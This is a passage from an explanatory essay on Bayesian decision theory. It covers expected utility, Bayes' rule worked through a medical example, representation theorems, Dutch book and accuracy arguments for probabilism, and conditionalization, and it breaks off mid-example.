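# Is Bayesian decision theory the foundation of rational choice and intelligence?

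## What does Bayesian decision theory claim?

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how a rational agent forms beliefs and makes choices under uncertainty. The agent is usually a person but can be anything that deliberates and acts. On this account, a rational agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to revise them in light of evidence. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how strongly it prefers each possible outcome, weighted by probability. The part about choice is also called expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to one's ends. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and psychologists all work with Bayesian decision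 theory, but they do not all make the same claim for it, and a good argument against one claim may not refute the others.

### The parts of a decision

A doctor has a patient who may have a disease that afflicts 1% of similar people. The doctor can choose between two acts, treating the patient or not. There are also two states, or ways the world may be that are outside the doctor's control: the patient is either ill or well. Each act in each state leads to an outcome. The doctor, choosing on the patient's behalf, gives every outcome a utility, a number that measures how strongly she prefers it.

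| | Patient is ill | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 |
| Leave | 0 | 100 |

Leonard Savage, the American statistician who gave the theory its best-known form, distinguished the states in a decision from its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that this separates belief from desire, because the agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes.

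Two of the doctor's utilities are arbitrary. She may assign any number to the worst outcome and any higher number to the best, here 0 and 100. Her preferences then determine the rest. Treated illness scores 80 because she is indifferent between treated illness for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of untreated health and a 20% chance of untreated illness. Needless treatment scores 90 because she is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contemporary decision theorists typically use "greater utility" to mean only that the agent prefers the outcome. Utility in this sense need not be pleasure, money or selfish advantage, since an agent can prefer to give its money away.

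Bayesian decision theory represents beliefs as credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence is different from an objective chance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Mary thinks the coin is fair, so her credence in heads is 0.5. The doctor's credence in illness is 0.01, which she took from the frequency of the disease.

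The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities over the states, each multiplied by the probability of that state:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

The expected utility of treatment is 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.9, and that of leaving the patient alone is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the doctor should leave her alone. More generally, if p is the credence that she is ill, treatment has an expected utility of 90 − 10p and leaving her alone has 100 − 100p. The two are equal at p = 1/9, about 11%, and treatment is better above that. The threshold is low because missing an illness loses 80 units of utility, while needless treatment loses only 10. Treatment can therefore be the right choice for a patient who is probably well.

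If the doctor doubled every utility and added 7, her threshold would stay at 1/9. If she instead raised the utility of needless treatment from 90 to 99, the four outcomes would keep the same ranking, but the threshold would fall to 1/81, or about 1.2%. The threshold therefore depends on the relative distances between the utilities as well as their order.

The formula also assumes that the act does not alter the probabilities of the states. Treatment tomorrow, for example, does not affect whether the patient has the disease today. But the assumption fails if a smoker deciding whether to quit uses the possible lengths of her life as states, since smoking shortens life. Under Savage's approach, she would choose other states, such as the ways her body might react to smoke. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead weighted each outcome by its probability given the act.

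### How evidence changes the choice

Suppose the doctor orders a blood test. It comes out positive for 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and for 9% of well people (its false-positive rate). Bayes' rule gives the credence she should hold in a hypothesis H once she has learned the evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, her credence before the test, and P(H | E) is the posterior, her credence after it. The vertical bar means "given". When an agent adopts the posterior as its new credence, Bayesians say it conditionalizes on the evidence.

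For a positive result, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator is the total probability of a positive result, for ill and well patients together, which is 0.009 + 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0981. The posterior is therefore about 9.2%. Of 10,000 such patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are well, and 891 of them test positive. So 90 of the 981 patients who test positive are ill.

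The first positive result raises the doctor's credence ninefold, to 9.2%, but she should still not treat, because this is below the threshold. A second positive result raises it to about 50%, and she should then treat, because treatment has an expected utility of about 85, compared with about 50 for not treating. The 50% figure is correct only if the two tests err independently. If a harmless quirk of the patient's blood causes every false positive, and does so each time the test is run, repeating the test adds no information and her credence stays at 9.2%.

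The same arithmetic gives the value of evidence. The first test alone has no value to this doctor, because she leaves the patient untreated whatever the result. After one positive result, a second test raises the expected utility of her best plan from about 90.8 to about 96.6, so she should order it unless doing so would reduce utility by more than about 5.8 units. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that any agent that conditionalizes and maximises expected utility will always look at free evidence that might change its decision.

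The starting credence of 1% did not come from Bayes' rule. A doctor who started at 20% would treat before any test, and nothing in the calculation would show that she was wrong. The theory sets a standard for how credences, utilities and choices fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a minimal account of rationality that doesn't address which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation.

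### A short history

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should value a game of chance by the average utility of its winnings, not by the average winnings (Zappia, 2026, *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*). He thought that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 and that a pauper could not. Thomas Bayes's essay on probability appeared in 1763, and Pierre-Simon Laplace built a general method of inference on the same ideas. The modern theory starts with Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In *Truth and probability* (1931), written in 1926, he argued that the odds a person will accept measure her degrees of belief, and he offered axioms of choice that imply the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, reached a similar view independently and published it in 1937. From 1939, Abraham Wald recast hypothesis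 testing and estimation as decision problems. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities in lotteries as given and proved that anyone whose preferences among the lotteries satisfy a few axioms chooses as if to maximise expected utility. Savage brought these lines of work together in 1954, deriving both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from his axioms. Zappia dates the arrival of a Bayesian mainstream in economics to the 1950s.

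### Judging, describing and designing

The same formula can serve in a normative theory, which is about how an agent ought to choose, or in a descriptive theory, which is about how agents do choose. Ramsey moved from the descriptive reading to the normative one within three years. His 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, replaced the psychological reading in his earlier paper with one in which probability is a condition of consistency for people who act to maximise expected utility.

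The theory can show both whether a choice is wrong and how much expected utility it loses. By her own figures, the doctor gives up about 1.7 units of expected utility if she treats after one positive result, and about 35 if she fails to treat after two. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica defends using the theory to judge choices. She argues that the ideal Bayesian's expected utility is an upper bound on what anyone could achieve with the same information, and that researchers need a benchmark like this to learn anything from people's departures from it. People can also apply the standard to their own decisions. Alan Turing and Good used Bayesian methods against the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and searchers used Bayesian analysis to locate the wreck of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the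 Atlantic in 2009.

Descriptive users of the theory want a model that fits how people behave or perceive. According to Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, neoclassical economists use expected utility theory to explain and predict choices under risk as well as to prescribe them. Some of them require only correct predictions and do not assume that shoppers or investors calculate expected utilities. Psychologists have built Bayesian models of vision, in which the visual system combines signals from the retina with prior expectations, such as that light comes from above. People cannot detect any such inference by introspection.

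Engineers tend to mix these uses. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, roboticists often start from an idealised Bayesian model of how an agent should find its way through an unfamiliar environment. They use the model to guide how they build or program a machine, and then to describe what the machine does.

### Four claims

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) argued that a science can be more secure than its foundations. He observed that the foundations are the most controversial part of many sciences, including physics and pure mathematics, and that common sense meanwhile keeps most practitioners out of serious trouble. Calling Bayesian decision theory a foundation therefore tells us little by itself, and the description can refer to at least four separate claims.

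One claim is that the theory defines rational choice: to choose rationally is to maximise expected utility, and an agent whose preferences do not fit the formula is to that extent irrational. Some philosophers treat this as a basic principle. Others argue for it, either from the policy's long-run results or from axioms of preference that they think no rational agent could reject. Experiments have little direct bearing on this claim, but a convincing case of someone who breaks the rule and is still perfectly reasonable would refute it. Critics have looked for such cases in choices that involve infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities or a simple dislike of risk.

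A different claim is that the theory describes an ideal that real agents should approach. A defender of this claim can admit that nobody meets the standard, but must explain what counts as getting closer and give some evidence that getting closer helps. Moving towards the ideal in one respect can make an agent's choices worse. Suppose a doctor ignores how rare the disease is and starts every patient at 50%, but is also so wary of treatment that she wants 95% certainty before she begins. One positive result raises her estimate to 91%, so she waits. A second raises it to 99%, so she treats. The ideal doctor would make the same choice at every step. If she corrected only her excessive wariness and treated at 11%, she would treat every patient, even before any test, because her estimate starts at 50%.

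The most modest claim is that the theory is a useful model when the agent can list its options and the relevant states, has some basis for the probabilities, and knows roughly what it wants. The evidence for this claim is how well the theory has worked in practice, preferably compared with rival methods on the same problems. Jessica adds that an analyst who is unsure of the utilities can try a range of them. In the medical case, treatment after two positive results is best for any utility of needless treatment above about 19, so the advice is robust. After one positive result, the advice changes from waiting to treating if that utility rises from 90 to 92, so a careful doctor would not rely on it heavily. The model can be useful in this way even if rational choice turns out to be something broader than maximising expected utility.

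The last claim is that intelligence consists in holding credences, updating them by Bayes' rule and maximising expected utility, or at least in coming close to this. This is a claim about what makes an agent capable, and it could be false of rational agents and true of no existing agent. Good performance on one task is weak evidence for it. A clinic that always treats after the second positive test makes the same choices as the Bayesian doctor without using probabilities. But if the disease spreads to 20% of patients, one positive result means a 71% chance of illness, and the doctor would treat then while the clinic would still wait for a second. Relevant evidence would have to come from performance across many changing problems, and from examining whether capable systems contain anything that functions as credences and utilities, or perform as well without them.

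People often fail to choose as the theory requires, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed from the 1970s on. They found, for example, that a random number can pull people's estimates of a distance toward it. Such findings count against expected utility theory as a description of how people choose, but they don't refute it as a norm for how people should choose. Similarly, a survey finding that doctors skip washing their hands wouldn't show that hand-washing is pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates the theory's descriptive failures from the question of what people should do.

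Still, facts about how people choose bear on the norm. The norm is harder to defend when thoughtful people understand it, see that their choice breaks it and still defend the choice with reasons, because the case for a norm of rationality rests partly on what seems reasonable after reflection. A mistake that someone corrects once she sees it doesn't raise this problem. Some arguments for the norm also have factual premises. If an argument assumes that people already have certain preferences, but they actually form them while answering the question, its premise is false.

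Savage faced a similar mismatch, but with statistical practice rather than ordinary choices. In 1954 he promised that his theory would justify the popular methods of the frequentists, the statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency. By 1971 he conceded that he had found no such justification for one method after another. He kept the theory and concluded that many of the methods were ill-founded. A frequentist could conclude from the same failure that the theory was ill-founded instead.

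## Do the representation theorems show that rational agents maximise expected utility?

An agent could rank gambles by their worst outcome, or by their most likely one, so the expected utility rule needs an argument. The best-known argument uses representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if to maximise expected utility. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, these theorems provide the most compelling arguments for the rule, because they derive it from minimal and plausible constraints on preference. Participants in this debate accept the mathematics but disagree about what follows from it for an agent's beliefs, desires and obligations.

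### Building a utility scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences among lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A prize in a lottery may be another lottery. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
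- Continuity: if she prefers C to B and B to A, then there is some lottery between C and A that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she prefers B to A, then she prefers a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C to a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. The same holds for any C and any percentages, as long as A and B have some chance.

The doctor scored each outcome by matching it with an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes Cardiff best (utility 1), Bangkok next and Amsterdam least (utility 0). If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, its utility is 3/4.

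Now suppose she can have either an 80% chance of Bangkok or a 55% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the consolation prize in both. Independence implies that replacing Bangkok with the gamble she likes equally well makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The 80% chance of Bangkok is therefore as good to her as a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance of Cardiff. Since 60% is better than 55%, she should take the Bangkok lottery.

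The same method works for any lottery. We replace each prize with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then add up the chances of getting the best outcome. This total is the lottery's expected utility, so an agent who obeys the axioms always prefers the lottery with higher expected utility. The method assumes that she cares only about the overall chances, not about how many stages the lottery has. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the quantity that can legitimately be averaged.

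The theorem gives no reason to accept the axioms. Completeness is doubtful when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually makes and doesn't require her to compare every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that she be able to fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

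Some people reject continuity because they say they would accept no risk of death for $10, but they would probably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. Independence is the most disputed axiom because the economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many thoughtful people break it. A separate argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which a series of trades leaves an agent with circular preferences worse off.

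### Deriving probabilities from preferences

In most real choices, unlike in lotteries, the probabilities are not given. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather records, but she must still judge whether they apply to that day. Savage therefore replaced lotteries with acts and showed how to derive an agent's probabilities from her preferences among them.

The idea is that people prefer to stake a prize on the event they think more likely. Suppose the mountaineer would rather stake a prize on fine weather tomorrow than on drawing one of the first 60 tickets out of 100, but would rather stake it on the first 61 tickets than on fine weather. If she thinks all the tickets equally likely, her credence in fine weather is between 0.60 and 0.61. More tickets would narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, acts resemble lotteries, so Savage could build utilities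 much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

These inferences depend on Savage's axioms. As well as completeness and transitivity, he required the sure-thing principle, under which an agent ignores any states where two acts have the same outcome. Suppose she prefers ticket A to ticket B:

| | Fine weather | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | Bottle of wine | $5 |
| Ticket B | Book | $5 |

The tickets pay different amounts only in fine weather, so her preference must depend on those amounts. If both paid $500 in bad weather instead of $5, the principle would require the same preference.

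Two other axioms let us infer the agent's beliefs from her bets. One requires that her preferences between outcomes stay the same whichever state occurs. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she bets on. If she would rather win $10 if the weather is fine than win $10 if a coin lands heads, she must have the same preference when the prize is $1,000. Savage also needed structural axioms, which make measurement possible and are hard to defend as demands of reason. The agent must prefer some acts to others, since otherwise her choices would reveal nothing. She must also be able to divide the states into events so improbable that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. The 100 tickets are a rough version of such a division. From these axioms, Savage derived a unique probability function, and a utility function that is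 unique apart from its zero and unit.

In Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatised, an agent has preferences among propositions, including propositions about her own acts. The theory therefore doesn't need to separate acts, states and outcomes. Its axioms are weaker in one respect, since they generally allow more than one probability function to fit her preferences.

### From description to obligation

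A common argument from these theorems is that an agent's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and if they do, she can be represented as an expected utility maximiser, so she ought to be one. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that this is invalid, because an agent can be representable as a maximiser without being one, just as we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

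They give the example of Jones, who has a glass of aged malt whisky in front of him. Drinking it has the highest expected utility by his own beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences as a whole match those of a puritan who maximises expected utility, they satisfy the axioms. The theorem then represents Jones as having the puritan's desires, although he doesn't. He has met every requirement in the argument so far without maximising his own expected utility.

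A defender might answer that Jones is impossible, because a person's desires are just whatever best fits her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this premise doesn't follow from the theorem. If it is a factual claim about psychology, it lacks evidence. Experiments have found that people's preferences regularly break the axioms, so nobody knows what would go on in the mind of someone who satisfied them all. If it is a definition, it makes the norm trivial. Anyone who has credences and utilities in the defined sense already maximises expected utility, and anyone whose preferences break the axioms has no expected utility to maximise.

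The defender could claim only that a rational agent chooses as if she maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that the theorem is then beside the point, since choosing in this way is the same as obeying the axioms, which the argument already assumed she does. They are right that the theorem adds no obligation beyond the axioms, but they understate its practical use. The traveller reported one indifference, about Bangkok, and from it she could work out her preference between two lotteries she had never considered. If her gut feeling disagreed with the result, she would know that some of her preferences conflicted. The theorem therefore gives someone who already accepts the axioms a good reason to use the formula.

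Expected utility theory can also be defended without representation theorems. Meacham and Weisberg would defend it as people defend ethical principles, by weighing its advantages and testing it against considered judgements about cases. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes probabilities and utilities as given. He starts from dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an act that does better in every state, and adds conditions under which she should be indifferent between acts. His approach avoids the gap in Jones's case because the probabilities are the agent's actual degrees of belief. But it does not help someone who doubts that she has numerical degrees of belief and desire.

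### What choices leave undetermined

Savage's probability function is unique only if we assume that beliefs are probabilities and that the agent averages utilities in the usual way. The philosopher Lyle Zynda drew attention in 2000 to representations that drop these assumptions. Suppose an agent's degree of belief in each event is the square of the probability Savage would assign. Her degree of belief that a fair coin will land heads is 0.25, and so is her degree of belief in tails, so her beliefs don't add up to 1. But when she chooses, she weights each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief, so she makes exactly the same choices as the standard Bayesian. Meacham and Weisberg mention a stranger rescaling, on which a probability of 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. It keeps all events in the same order of likelihood, and an agent with these beliefs could have the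 same preferences if she followed a different decision rule.

Defenders can reply that the standard description is simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that some other formula might better match how an agent makes decisions, but suggest that inference to the best explanation favours expected utility. This seems reasonable for an imaginary agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom, if her preferences are all we know about her. The argument is much weaker for real people. Meacham and Weisberg cite several rival theories, including prospect theory, that predict human choices more accurately at the same level of abstraction.

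Zynda's response was to treat as real only what all the representations share, which is the order in which an agent ranks events by likelihood. On this view, she can think rain more likely than snow, but the numbers used to represent her confidence are a matter of convention. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then no longer say that she thinks rain much more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another.

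This objection overstates the loss when the agent can also rank bets on tickets. She might think rain is exactly as likely as drawing one of the first 70 of 100 equally likely tickets, and snow as likely as drawing one of the first 10. Her ranking alone would then show that she thinks rain is seven times as likely as snow. Someone who matches rain with only 40 tickets is less confident of rain than she is. But these comparisons require a great many judgements about tickets that real people may not have.

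A different problem arises when the value of a prize depends on the state in which the agent receives it. Suppose a farmer's credence in a drought is 0.25, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her in a drought as in a normal year. She is indifferent between a small bet on drought and an equal bet on a normal year, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. An observer who follows Savage assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, so he concludes that her credence in a drought is 0.5.

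| | Drought: credence × value of $1 | Normal year: credence × value of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer's actual attitudes | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| The observer's description | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |

Both rows predict the same choices, because only the product of credence and utility affects what she does. The observer can therefore get her credences wrong even if her preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Watching her respond to evidence wouldn't help, because a forecast that is twice as likely in a drought year as in a normal one would double the drought product relative to the other in both rows. The observer could ask her how likely she thinks a drought is, but then he would be using evidence about her beliefs that doesn't come from her choices. Some critics add that if the argument from the theorem worked, it would also show that we ought to value each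 outcome the same in every state, which the farmer has no reason to do.

The observer could instead count a dollar in a drought and a dollar in a normal year as two separate outcomes. But Savage's method uses constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, so one of them would have to give the farmer "a dollar in a drought" in a year with no drought. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call Savage's reliance on constant acts a highly problematic assumption that he didn't include among his axioms. They have since shown that essentially the same result needs only two constant acts. This removes most of the impossible acts, but the observer still needs two outcomes that each have the same value to the farmer in every state, and he can't identify them from her bets alone.

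### Can any behaviour fit?

If we can describe outcomes however we like, the axioms may rule out nothing. Suppose a buyer prefers car B to car A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is more beautiful. Her preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity. But we could say that "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different outcomes, and do the same for the other cars. She then has three preferences among six outcomes, with no circle. The same trick removes any other inconsistency. It also creates preferences that nobody could test, such as one between "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", because no one can face that choice.

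*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, extended this argument in 2018 in response to the view that advanced AI systems must pursue goals because expected utility theory requires it. A utility function can be defined over whole histories of the world. Any sequence of behaviour, even that of a robot twitching at random all day, therefore maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it occurs and 0 to every other history.

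Preferences over histories can be sensible. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger, who paid to fly out and paid again to return to where she started. The passenger isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. So a defender of the theory can't avoid the problem by insisting that only final results matter. Grace disagrees with Shah's wider conclusion and argues that coherence still puts some pressure on agents to pursue goals.

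One reply is that the theory has content as long as we fix the outcomes and utilities before we look at the choice. The traveller who liked Bangkok as much as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff had to prefer an 80% chance of Bangkok to a 55% chance of Cardiff. If she chose the chance of Cardiff while still caring only about the holidays, she would have broken an axiom. By contrast, a utility function that we fit to the robot's completed day doesn't predict its next twitch. This reply shows that the theory need not be empty, but it leaves open which descriptions of the outcomes we should start with.

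The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A polite guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one is consistent, because taking the last apple is rude and she has a reason to avoid rudeness. The car buyer can't use this defence unless she can say why it matters to her which other car was on offer. Broome's rule allows the axioms to constrain preferences, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and the formal theory was supposed to do without such judgements.

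Other defenders accept that utility is only a summary of preference. On their view, "maximise expected utility" adds no instruction beyond the axioms, and there is no separate quantity inside the agent that she ought to maximise. Jones's case is then no objection, since his utilities are whatever his preferences imply. But this view limits what the theory can criticise or explain. If preference means no more than a tendency to choose, an agent who must always choose something satisfies completeness automatically. Meacham and Weisberg also complain that if utility reflects every impulse and habit, it becomes a mere residue of preference.

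They describe people who will drive across town to save $10 by paying $40 for groceries instead of $50, but won't make the same trip to save $10 by paying $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. If utility only summarises preferences, we can say that these shoppers enjoy a large percentage discount, and their choices are consistent. Under Broome's rule, we would first have to decide whether the percentage discount is worth caring about when the money saved is the same.

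## Must rational beliefs obey probability theory and Bayes' rule?

Representation theorems derive credences from preferences, so they are little help to someone who doubts that her preferences reveal her beliefs. Other arguments start with credences and try to show that something is wrong with any that break the laws of probability. These laws require a credence of 1 in anything certain and no credence below 0. They also require additivity: if two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of the credences in each. Philosophers call the view that rational credences obey these laws probabilism. It is very demanding, since it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved.

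Suppose a gardener has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. One or the other is certain to happen, so her two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1.

### A sure loss

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the best-known argument against such credences to a passing remark by Ramsey. Suppose the gardener thinks $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.50 is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses $0.10 whether or not it rains. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, he would have bought both tickets from her for $0.90 and collected $1.

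The Dutch book theorem generalises this by showing that a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit from anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability. If her prices obey those laws, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee him a profit. Each bet at her fair price has an expected value of zero for her, so the whole set does too, but a set that lost her money in every state would have a negative expected value.

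The Dutch book theorem is about betting prices, so an argument about beliefs needs further premises. According to the blog post *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, these are that an agent's credence in a claim fixes what she should pay for a bet on it, and that credences are irrational if they require her to make dominated choices.

The first premise is the weaker one, because it ignores any dislike of gambling and assumes the gardener will pay for each ticket separately without noticing that the pair can only return $1. The philosopher Brian Hedden raised a deeper objection in 2013. He argued that an agent should decide what to pay by calculating expected utility, even if her credences are incoherent. If the gardener pays $0.60 for the rain ticket, she gains $0.40 if it rains and loses $0.60 if it doesn't. By her own credences, the expected value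 is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −$0.06, so she should refuse. The most she should pay is about $0.545 for the rain ticket and $0.455 for the other. Those prices add to $1, so the bookmaker has no sure profit.

But she can still make a dominated choice. She might be offered a choice between $1.05 for certain and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and $1.01 if it doesn't. If her credence in a certainty is 1, she values the first option at $1.05 and the second at 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.01 = $1.105. She picks the ticket, although it pays less whether or not it rains. The post proves that an agent who calculates this way can be sure of avoiding such choices only if her credences are probabilities, or probabilities all scaled down by the same factor. To rule out scaled-down probabilities, the post restores the link between credence and price in a few special cases. Otherwise, an agent with credence 0.01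 in rain and 0 in no rain would have to pay up to $1 for the rain ticket, which she could reasonably refuse to do.

This rescues much of the argument, but only for agents who calculate expected utility in the ordinary way. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has described another way to price bets that lets an agent with certain kinds of incoherent credences escape every Dutch book and some of the dominance arguments. The gardener's credences are therefore dangerous when combined with particular rules for acting on them, so a defender of probabilism has to defend the rule as well.

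Another objection, made by Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara in 1979, is that losing money doesn't show a fault in the gardener's beliefs, because it has no bearing on whether they are true. Brian Skyrms replied that the bookmaker is only a dramatic device for showing an inconsistency. The two tickets together amount to $1 for certain, but the gardener values them at $1.10, so she values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), Joyce accepts this reading but points out that the inconsistency is still in what she values, whereas he wants to find a fault in what she believes.

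### Accuracy without bets

Joyce's idea was to judge credences by how close they come to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the gap between each credence and its ideal, then adds up the squares. If it rains, the gardener's penalty is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. She could have done better:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
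|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair is more accurate whether or not it rains. If we plot her credence in rain on one axis and her credence in no rain on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), which is ideal if it rains, to (0, 1), which is ideal if it doesn't. Her own pair lies off the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to the nearest point on the line reduces her squared distance from each end by 0.005, the square of the distance she moved.

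De Finetti proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a lower squared-error penalty in every possible state. He presented the result as a game in which a player names numbers and pays a fine. Joyce replaced the fine with inaccuracy itself. He assumed that a rational believer aims for accurate credences, and that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions. Squared error meets them, but so do other measures. One condition is that moving a single credence closer to the truth always reduces inaccuracy. Another is that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. From the six conditions, Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate in every possible state.

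The choice of measure matters. When we add up the gaps without squaring them, the gardener's penalty is 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't, and credences of 0.55 and 0.45 get the same penalties. For any pair of credences in rain and no rain, the two penalties add up to 2, so no pair can dominate another.

Absolute error, as this measure is called, also has bizarre results. In a race between three evenly matched horses, a credence of 1/3 in each horse gets a penalty of 4/3 whichever one wins, while a credence of 0 in each gets a penalty of only 1. Someone minimising absolute error would therefore be certain that each horse will lose, despite knowing that one will win. But a defender of probabilism needs an independent reason to reject the measure, because rejecting it merely for rewarding incoherence would assume the conclusion. In *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, Maher argues that two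 of Joyce's six conditions are implausible and that Joyce's argument fails without them.

Most recent versions use a different condition, strict propriety. A measure is strictly proper if every coherent agent expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others. Absolute error is not strictly proper. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects an error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if she keeps it, and 0.4 if she becomes certain of rain. With squared error, she expects 0.24 if she keeps it and 0.4 if she becomes certain, so she has no reason to exaggerate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the dominance result holds for every continuous, strictly proper measure, and coherent credences are never dominated.

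Joyce defended strict propriety in 2009 by arguing that, for any coherent credences, there could be evidence that makes them the only rational ones to hold, such as the news that the chance of rain is exactly 60%. A good measure of accuracy shouldn't then give the believer a reason to abandon them. This is a plausible reason to reject absolute error, but it favors coherent credences from the start. Someone who thought that incoherent credences could also be the right response to some evidence would want the same protection for them, and squared error wouldn't provide it. The accuracy argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already accept that coherent credences can be rational and are undecided only about incoherent ones.

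Even if the gardener accepts that her credences are faulty, dominance doesn't identify the right replacement. In an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that dominates hers by squared error changes her credence in heads, the one that matches her evidence. The obvious repair is 0.7 and 0.3. Given the known chance, that pair is more accurate on average, but it doesn't dominate hers because it does worse if the coin lands tails. Easwaran and Fitelson concluded that a believer might be right to keep such credences. A more natural conclusion is that she should change her credence in tails, though dominance alone doesn't justify that change.

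### Planning to update

The laws of probability constrain only the credences an agent holds at one time. She could obey them in the morning and in the evening, yet change her mind at random in between. Conditionalization rules this out, but it needs a separate argument.

Suppose the gardener has made her credences coherent and is waiting for the forecast. Her credence that it will predict rain is 0.5, and her credence that it will predict rain and be right is 0.4. Her credence in rain given a forecast of rain is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. But she distrusts forecasters once she hears them, so she plans to adopt a credence in rain of only 0.6 if the forecast predicts it.

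In *Why conditionalize?*, written in 1972 as a course handout, Lewis (1999) showed how to exploit such a plan with bets at different times. Before the forecast, a bookmaker sells the gardener a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if it rains, with a full refund unless the forecast predicts rain. He also sells her a ticket for $0.10 that pays $0.20 if the forecast predicts rain. Both prices are fair by her credences. If the forecast does predict rain, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for $0.60, which she now thinks is fair.

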